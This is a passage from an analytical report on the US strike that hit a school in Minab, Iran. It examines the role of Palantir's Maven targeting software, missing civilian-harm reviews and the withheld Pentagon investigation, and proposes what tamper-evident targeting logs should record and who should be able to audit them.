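Planners entered the school site and other potential targets into Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, without correcting the site's classification. The Los Angeles Times cites people involved in the investigation as saying that the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day, and that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

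The same officials said that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. That expectation may have come from Palantir, which promised warnings about ageing intelligence in its 2023 brochure, but there is no evidence that anyone at Central Command had read it.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. A contract can therefore establish Palantir's obligations to the Pentagon without showing what an officer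 reasonably believed about the information the software displayed.

None of this suggests that an algorithm mistook the school for a barracks. People had classified the site as military years earlier, and the first reports blamed outdated data. Cohen's sources also blamed commanders and did not mention Maven. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* goes beyond this evidence by listing Minab as a documented case of AI-assisted target selection. Maven handled the target, but the public doesn't know whether its ranking moved the school up the list or officers would have chosen the site anyway. The saved ranking and the factors behind it would help answer that.

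The two accounts are also hard to reconcile. If the databases contained warnings about old data, people at Central Command would not have needed to rely on Maven for them. The warnings may not have carried over into Maven, or the commanders who bypassed them may not have told the staff who used Maven. The logs could show which explanation is right.

| What the logs might show | What this would suggest | Who would have most to explain |
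|---|---|---|
| An officer opened a warning on the Minab entry and dismissed it | The officer knew the entry might be wrong | That officer, and anyone who had told staff to skip rechecks |
| A single order set aside the warnings for the whole list | The command accepted the risk without looking at each site | The commander who gave the order |
| The database had a warning, but Maven did not display it | Maven's users may honestly have thought the data was current | Those who connected the systems and tested the connection |
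| The Minab entry had no warning | Nobody had marked the entry as old | The office that maintained the entry, and planners who did not check a new image |

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for facts that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. The additions suggest that automatic checks of this kind are technically possible. They are not an admission of fault, and American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of negligence, partly because that would discourage repairs. Planners did not have these functions in February, but they could have looked at a recent satellite image.

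### No review by civilian-harm staff

Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. They attributed this to staff cuts and to a decision not to involve the teams in planning. According to people with direct knowledge, Hegseth had cut the staff of several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

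The reviews were not mandatory, so the lack of one does not by itself prove a breach of the law. But they had become routine in recent years, which is evidence that they were feasible. At ten minutes per target, a team of ten could have looked at 1,000 targets in about 17 hours, while the one remaining person would have needed about four working weeks.

*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that current and former officials thought the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. That claim covers many strikes and is harder to make about a single one. The officials who described the Minab inquiry were unsure whether a review would have raised questions about the school. Such reviews include mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, so a reviewer would at least have had reason to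 ask what the neighbouring buildings were. But a reviewer who used the same outdated database might have repeated its mistake.

The staffing orders and planning e-mails could show who made each decision. An order from Hegseth to cut the teams would be evidence about policy, while a message excluding the remaining person from the planning would suggest that someone at Central Command was responsible. The command says it is working on the problem. In October it held a symposium on reducing civilian harm with technical experts and some foreign allies, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

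### The missing damage assessment

Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two phases of the battle damage assessment within a week, and that their results indicated the United States had hit the school. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third phase. Cohen's sources said DIA analysts almost always carry it out after a noteworthy strike, reviewing all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence.

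A US official told CNN that the internal investigation was meant to replace the third phase. The official said the two could not run at the same time because the case needed a body with no connection to the agencies involved in the strike. This argument has some merit, since the DIA had reportedly supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing the results of its own mistake. But the DIA had taken part in the earlier phases, and an independent investigator could have used the DIA's analysis as evidence without adopting its conclusions.

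The argument also weakened with time. The investigator, a general from outside Central Command whom the Pentagon has not named, submitted the findings in April. The official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further examination. A full review of old satellite images would have helped with that examination.

One source offered a different explanation, that the Pentagon was in "damage control". In 2025 a third-phase DIA assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. Those events give officials a possible motive to avoid another such assessment, but do not prove they acted on it. A written request for the third phase, along with a refusal that gave a reason, would be much better evidence.

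A third-phase assessment would not have determined who was at fault, as one of the sources conceded. Analysts would have studied the damage and the imagery, which could not have established what a planner believed. The interviews with service members involved in the strike are more likely to contain that information. According to the sources, Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see the interviews, although this material could have helped commanders still launching strikes on Iran to avoid similar mistakes.

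Trump told Fox News in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened and suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated". Damage assessments that his own forces completed in March had already shown whose missile it was. American doctrine also calls for a report on each cruise-missile launch, which could confirm the time and the intended target.

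### The UN mission's finding of recklessness

On 17 September, the UN-appointed Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at a sports complex in the town of Lamerd, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Central Command has denied carrying out the Lamerd strike.

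The experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, Gulf News reports. They ruled out a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the base next door. Their conclusion agrees with what officials told Bloomberg about the site's classification, and it removes one possible defence, that the weapon missed its target.

The UN mission said that the Americans had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Officials had traced the mistake to the site's old classification. Both accounts may be true if planners thought the commander was in a building they already believed belonged to the Guard. Intelligence about a person's location can go out of date within hours, so an investigator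 should look for a recent report that gives a source and a time. If there was one, somebody was paying attention to this site shortly before the attack, which would make the failure to look at a current image harder to excuse.

The mission found that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". It said the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. This finding is close to Bo's position and goes beyond Rona's assumption of good faith. The bypassed warnings would be the best evidence of recklessness if the logs confirm them.

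The finding concerns the United States as a whole and does not identify a person who was aware of the risk. A prosecutor would need to identify one, and might also have to meet a stricter definition of the crime. Additional Protocol I classes an indiscriminate attack as a grave breach if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm. An officer who knew only that the data was old could argue that they did not know the attack would cause any particular harm.

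The report is not legally binding. A White House spokesperson accused the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. As reported by Gulf News, neither response addressed the evidence about the school. If the Pentagon has a log showing a recent and careful check of the building, it could publish the log to rebut the finding of recklessness.

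### The withheld report

Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had promised Congress transparency. But in October, The Straits Times reported that Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon personnel they intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The newspaper's sources, again anonymous, said nobody had made a final decision on timing. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

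Members of Congress tried several ways to get the report. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted it (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July, lawmakers publicly demanded its release (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). About two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. On 8 October, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers sent Hegseth questions about civilian casualties in Iran.

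The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, but the 30 days do not begin as long as the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. A fixed date, or a demand for the version submitted in April, would be harder to avoid. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the release of the Minab report and other civilian-harm investigations. Negotiators were still working on a final text in October.

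On 9 November, after the elections, Republican Representative Thomas Massie introduced eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth. One cites Minab and accuses him of ignoring laws that require American forces to minimise civilian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *What are the impeachment articles facing Pete Hegseth?* (2026). Hegseth denies wrongdoing. House Republicans blocked the measure, CBS News' *Why did Hegseth face an impeachment push?* (2026) reported.

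The Pentagon had still not given reasons for the strike by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report that draws on *The Atlantic*. The Russian report also said the Pentagon had refused a senator's request to visit Al Udeid, the air base in Qatar where Central Command has a headquarters. There was no sign that the Pentagon had released the investigation by 5 December.

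Democrats, who won the November elections, have promised their own investigations of Hegseth's time in office, according to Fox 4 News' *Hegseth impeachment vote looms in the House*. With control of a committee, they could subpoena the April report and the records behind it, including the analyst's 2019 note and the logs of the bypassed warnings.

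## What would a record need to contain to show who was responsible?

A subpoena for the Minab logs can produce only what people and software saved. No published American rule lists what a system must save each time it recommends a target, and the main allied and international texts are no more specific.

### What the rules require now

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It includes the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Under the "traceable" principle, staff must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation". The principle mostly concerns how engineers build a system. A good manual and a test report could satisfy it even if no record showed why the system marked a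 particular car.

Another clause requires technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". That comes closer to a duty to keep logs, but it does not specify what the logs should contain or how long to keep them.

The directive also excludes systems that "are not weapon systems", which probably leaves out much of the software that recommends targets but does not fire at them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to software that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine this would be a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software-driven chain that leads to a strike as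 a weapon system.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline fell in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* noted, but there was no sign of a published update by 5 December. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for protecting free speech and privacy but does not mention records of strikes. It also orders a classified annex and a policy with reporting requirements for AI in national security systems, so there may be stricter logging rules that outsiders cannot read.

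The Pentagon's other recent documents give little reason to expect them. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's January strategy for speeding up the use of AI leaves out ethical use. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the new text warns that AI needs "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. The doctrine also envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while a person monitors them. Unless such a system logged what the monitor saw and did, the only evidence of human judgment might be that no one stopped the action.

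Allied and international texts use similarly general words.

| Text | Operative words | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | "auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" | Binds Pentagon staff; victims cannot enforce it |
| NATO's principles for AI, 2021 | AI will be "appropriately understandable and transparent" | A political commitment by the allies |
| Britain's JSP 936, 2024, which puts the defence ministry's AI principles into practice | Outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Binds ministry staff as internal policy; gives victims no claim |
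| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Documentation "auditable by their relevant defense personnel" | None; states that endorse it make a political promise |
| UN guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" | None by themselves |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, 2024 | Affirms that international law applies to military AI | A recommendation |

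The political declaration launched by the United States has one advantage over the directive. It explicitly covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, according to an account on the website of the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing. Blanchard and Bruun write that international talks have mostly focused on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. A second General Assembly resolution, in late 2025, mainly arranged further discussions.

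None of these texts gives a bereaved family a right to see a log. The enforceable duties come from older laws on archives and evidence, which apply to whatever records exist but do not specify what software must record.

The Pentagon has a more exact rule for software development. Since September 2026, its software teams have had to record the "models, versions, and significant datasets" they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. No published rule requires recording the same details when AI helps choose a target.

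### The bills in Congress

Several bills would create a duty to keep targeting records. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require systems to keep "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail for a review after an attack, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". The Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar duty in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Congress had not finished that bill as of 17 November, according to *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026).

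The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, covers weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets as well as those that attack them. Officials would have to check for "secure logging to enable traceability" before a system entered service. But this advance review would not apply to weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, so many systems that only recommend targets would not be checked, though they would still have to keep records.

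Schiff's bill would also make one "designated commander", the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system, accountable for each attack or class of attacks. But that officer could be an admiral who is accountable for every strike in a campaign. Representative Don Beyer's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), would be more useful to an investigator because it would identify each person who authorised, supervised or could terminate the use of force.

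Beyer's bill would also require, for five years, that someone verify each target with a second source or with data that did not come exclusively from AI. This would catch some of a detector's errors, but it might not have helped at Minab, where planners could have cited their old database entry as the second source. The record therefore needs to show the source's date as well as its origin.

"Decision logic" is the hardest of these terms to put into practice. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reaches a decision. A contractor could satisfy a badly drafted rule by saving a language model's unreliable explanation of its output, so the rule should require contractors to save the model, its settings and its inputs.

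### What to save for each recommendation

The list below is based on the proposals in Congress, the Pentagon's rule for software and the gaps in the records of the strikes already described. The last column shows whom each entry might lead investigators to.

| Field | Question it would answer | Whom it might lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Whether software proposed or ranked the target: yes, no or unknown | Did AI play a part? | The unit that ran the software |
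| A copy of the inputs, with the date someone collected each one | How old was the information? | The office that maintained the source |
| Software and model versions, with settings | Can investigators repeat the result? | Those who tested and approved that version |
| Score and threshold, and who set the threshold | How strong was the recommendation, and how much error had the force accepted? | The officer who set the threshold |
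| Warnings shown and overridden | Who knew that the entry might be wrong? | The person who dismissed the warning, or ordered others to |
| Alternatives on the screen | Could someone have chosen a less harmful weapon or time? | The person who chose |
| Reviewer's name, role, times and files opened | Who checked what, and for how long? | The reviewer, and whoever set the pace |
| Reason in the reviewer's own words | What did the reviewer claim to believe? | The reviewer |
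| Later changes, with the earlier text | Did anyone rewrite the entry after the strike? | The person who edited it |
| Strike number and any casualty report | Which recommendation led to which deaths? | The command responsible for the strike |

The first and last fields take little effort to record and would have helped most in the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, where US Central Command could not match the strike to the targets its technology chief had described. The first field needs an "unknown" option, because a clerk forced to choose between yes and no may enter a guess that readers later mistake for a finding.

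The record has to identify the exact version of the model. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would make a system's official verification valid for three years and extend it to substantially similar variants. Maven's developers have worked in 90-day cycles, so about a dozen versions could appear under one verification. An investigator could not tell from the product's name alone which version had marked the target.

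Software should also keep its entries for targets that reviewers rejected, so that investigators can calculate a rejection rate.

A hypothetical case shows how the fields work together. A system recommends a building as a barracks with a score of 0.71, which passes only because a colonel lowered the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 that morning. The newest image is 400 days old, but a general has ordered staff to skip age warnings for the whole list. A captain opens the file for 40 seconds, writes "as listed" and approves the target, which turns out to be a clinic.

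A log of approvals would list only the captain. The fuller record shows that the building would not have reached the captain's screen without the colonel's change, and that the general had removed the check most likely to expose the error. This does not clear the captain, who gave no independent reason. It also does not prove that the colonel acted wrongly, since the colonel may have had a good reason to accept more false alarms if careful checks were to follow. The investigator would need to ask whether the colonel knew about the general's order.

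The Pentagon maintains that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is a reason for a record to identify the people in the chain of command as well as the operator.

### Detecting a changed entry

A detailed log is weak evidence if someone can edit it undetected after a strike. Software can make edits detectable by calculating a hash, a short digital fingerprint of a text or file. Any change to the contents almost certainly changes the hash. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash whether the input is one word or an hour of video.

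In a hash-chained log, the software follows the same steps for every entry:

1. It writes the entry and adds the fingerprint of the entry before it.
2. It calculates a new fingerprint from both and stores it.
3. At set intervals, it sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the unit.

A checker later repeats the calculation from the first entry and compares the results.

A toy version can be computed by hand. It adds up the numbers in the entry, reading 02:05 as 205, then adds three times the previous fingerprint and keeps the last three digits of the total. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so it uses zero.

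| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 02:05, software recommends target 417 with a score of 62 | 205 + 417 + 62 + (3 × 0) = 684 | 684 |
| 02:09, software warns that the image is 99 days old | 209 + 99 + (3 × 684) = 2,360 | 360 |
| 02:14, user 88 approves target 417 | 214 + 88 + 417 + (3 × 360) = 1,799 | 799 |

Suppose somebody changes "99 days" to "9 days" after the strike. The second fingerprint becomes 270, but the third entry still contains the old value, 360, so the two no longer match. A careful forger would also recalculate the third fingerprint, which gives 529. The log is then consistent again, and only someone with a copy of the original third fingerprint, 799, can tell that it was changed.

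The outside copy is therefore essential. Without it, a person who controls the system can rewrite the whole log or delete the last few entries, because the shortened chain still fits together. If the software sends a copy once an hour, someone could still alter up to an hour of entries undetected. (The toy rule is easy to cheat, since adding 90 to another number in the same entry would restore the old total. Cryptographers design real hash functions to make such substitutions impractical.)

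A chain also cannot prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If an analyst gave an old photograph today's date, the log would preserve the wrong date. The log also cannot show a doubt that someone voiced but nobody recorded.

A fingerprint can help with records that stay secret. On the night of a strike, a military could give an outside body the fingerprint of a drone video without giving it the video. If the video emerged ten years later, a judge could check that it was the same file. If the file had disappeared, the fingerprint would show that a file had existed, though it could not restore it. Short entries need extra protection, because an outsider could guess the text and test each guess against the fingerprint. The software can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before making the fingerprint.

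### What logging would cost

Writing a reason takes effort from the reviewer, unlike saving a score or the time of a click. If reviewers spent one minute writing a reason for each of 1,000 targets, it would take about 17 hours in total, or 50 minutes each for a team of 20, which is about 7 per cent of a 12-hour shift. That is a reasonable amount of time for deliberate strikes, but troops under fire may not have a minute to write. For them, recording the radio and the screen would be more realistic than filling in a form.

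Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls should not constrain AI unnecessarily. Beyer's bill would require the Pentagon to report within a year how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force, which would test that concern.

Storing video of each target would take little space. At five megabits a second, an hour of video takes up about 2.25 gigabytes, so an hour for each of 1,000 targets would fit on one commercial hard disk. Keeping everything that the detectors scanned and ignored would take far more space, but a force could keep that material for weeks, and longer only where a strike or a complaint followed.

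The security risk is more serious. An enemy who obtained a complete log could learn which sources the force trusts and the confidence level at which the software marks a vehicle, and could use that information to hide vehicles. Units near the front could send entries to a protected archive and keep no local copy, but a central archive would be a more valuable target for hackers and spies.

Reviewers can also fill in the form without thinking. If they must give a reason 50 times a day, they will soon paste the same sentence. Leaving the field blank by default would help, as would having someone check a random sample of reasons against the images.

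People may also avoid writing down doubts that could later appear in court. Kelly's U.S. Senate bill tries to encourage candour by letting operators report unreliable systems "without fear of reprisal". It would also create a central record of incidents and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting. The American aviation scheme works partly because NASA removes names from the reports and the regulator generally does not use the reports to punish the people who sent them.

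A confidential reporting scheme is better suited to learning than to proof, because it removes the names and times a prosecutor needs. A force could use a confidential channel for general concerns about a system and a permanent log for warnings about a particular target. An analyst who sees children in a yard should use the log, because the person about to approve the attack needs to read the warning immediately.

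### Who should be able to read the log

Neither Kelly's bill nor Schiff's gives an outside body a right to inspect the logs. Schiff's bill would let Pentagon staff with the right clearance audit the systems. Kelly's would give congressional defence committees classified briefings on trends at least twice a year, but these might never cover a particular strike. The Senate committee's text would require the Pentagon's testing office to ensure that the systems work as expected, although this year's budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, Liang reports.

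| Reader | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The force's own auditors | Quick access and technical knowledge | Depend on the command they check |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Can see classified files and works outside the chain of command | The president can dismiss the inspector; the defense secretary can block some inquiries but must give Congress reasons |
| A congressional committee | Can issue subpoenas and withhold money | Depends on who controls the committee |
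| A judge in a closed hearing | Can make a binding decision | Acts only when someone sues; in British closed hearings, the claimant cannot see the secret evidence |
| A permanent inspector with security clearance | Could check random samples without waiting for a complaint | Would need a new law, technical staff and protection from dismissal |
| A UN inquiry | Independent of the state under investigation | Sees only what the state or other sources provide |

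A permanent inspector is the most promising of these for routine strikes, because families often do not know which country bombed them, let alone whether software recommended the target. Britain has a comparable office for surveillance, though it does not review targeting. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, inspects the intelligence agencies' use of intrusive powers and publishes an annual report that omits the most sensitive parts.

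Such an inspector could also hold the outside copies of the fingerprints. The military would keep its secret files, and the inspector could choose 50 approvals at random each month and ask for the complete records. If a record had changed or disappeared, the inspector would know before anyone sued, while the people who made the decision could still remember it.

Random checks would also make good logs more useful to the force itself. An inspector might find that reviewers in one unit approved every recommendation, or that the software had stopped displaying warnings about old data after an update. Commanders could correct both problems before the next strike, without a finding that someone had committed a crime.

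Courts would still have to deal with individual claims, and legislators with policy. An inspector who found a serious failure would therefore need the power to send the record to a prosecutor and to tell Congress if the Pentagon refused access. Without that power, the inspector could know who had overridden a warning but be unable to tell anyone who could act on it.
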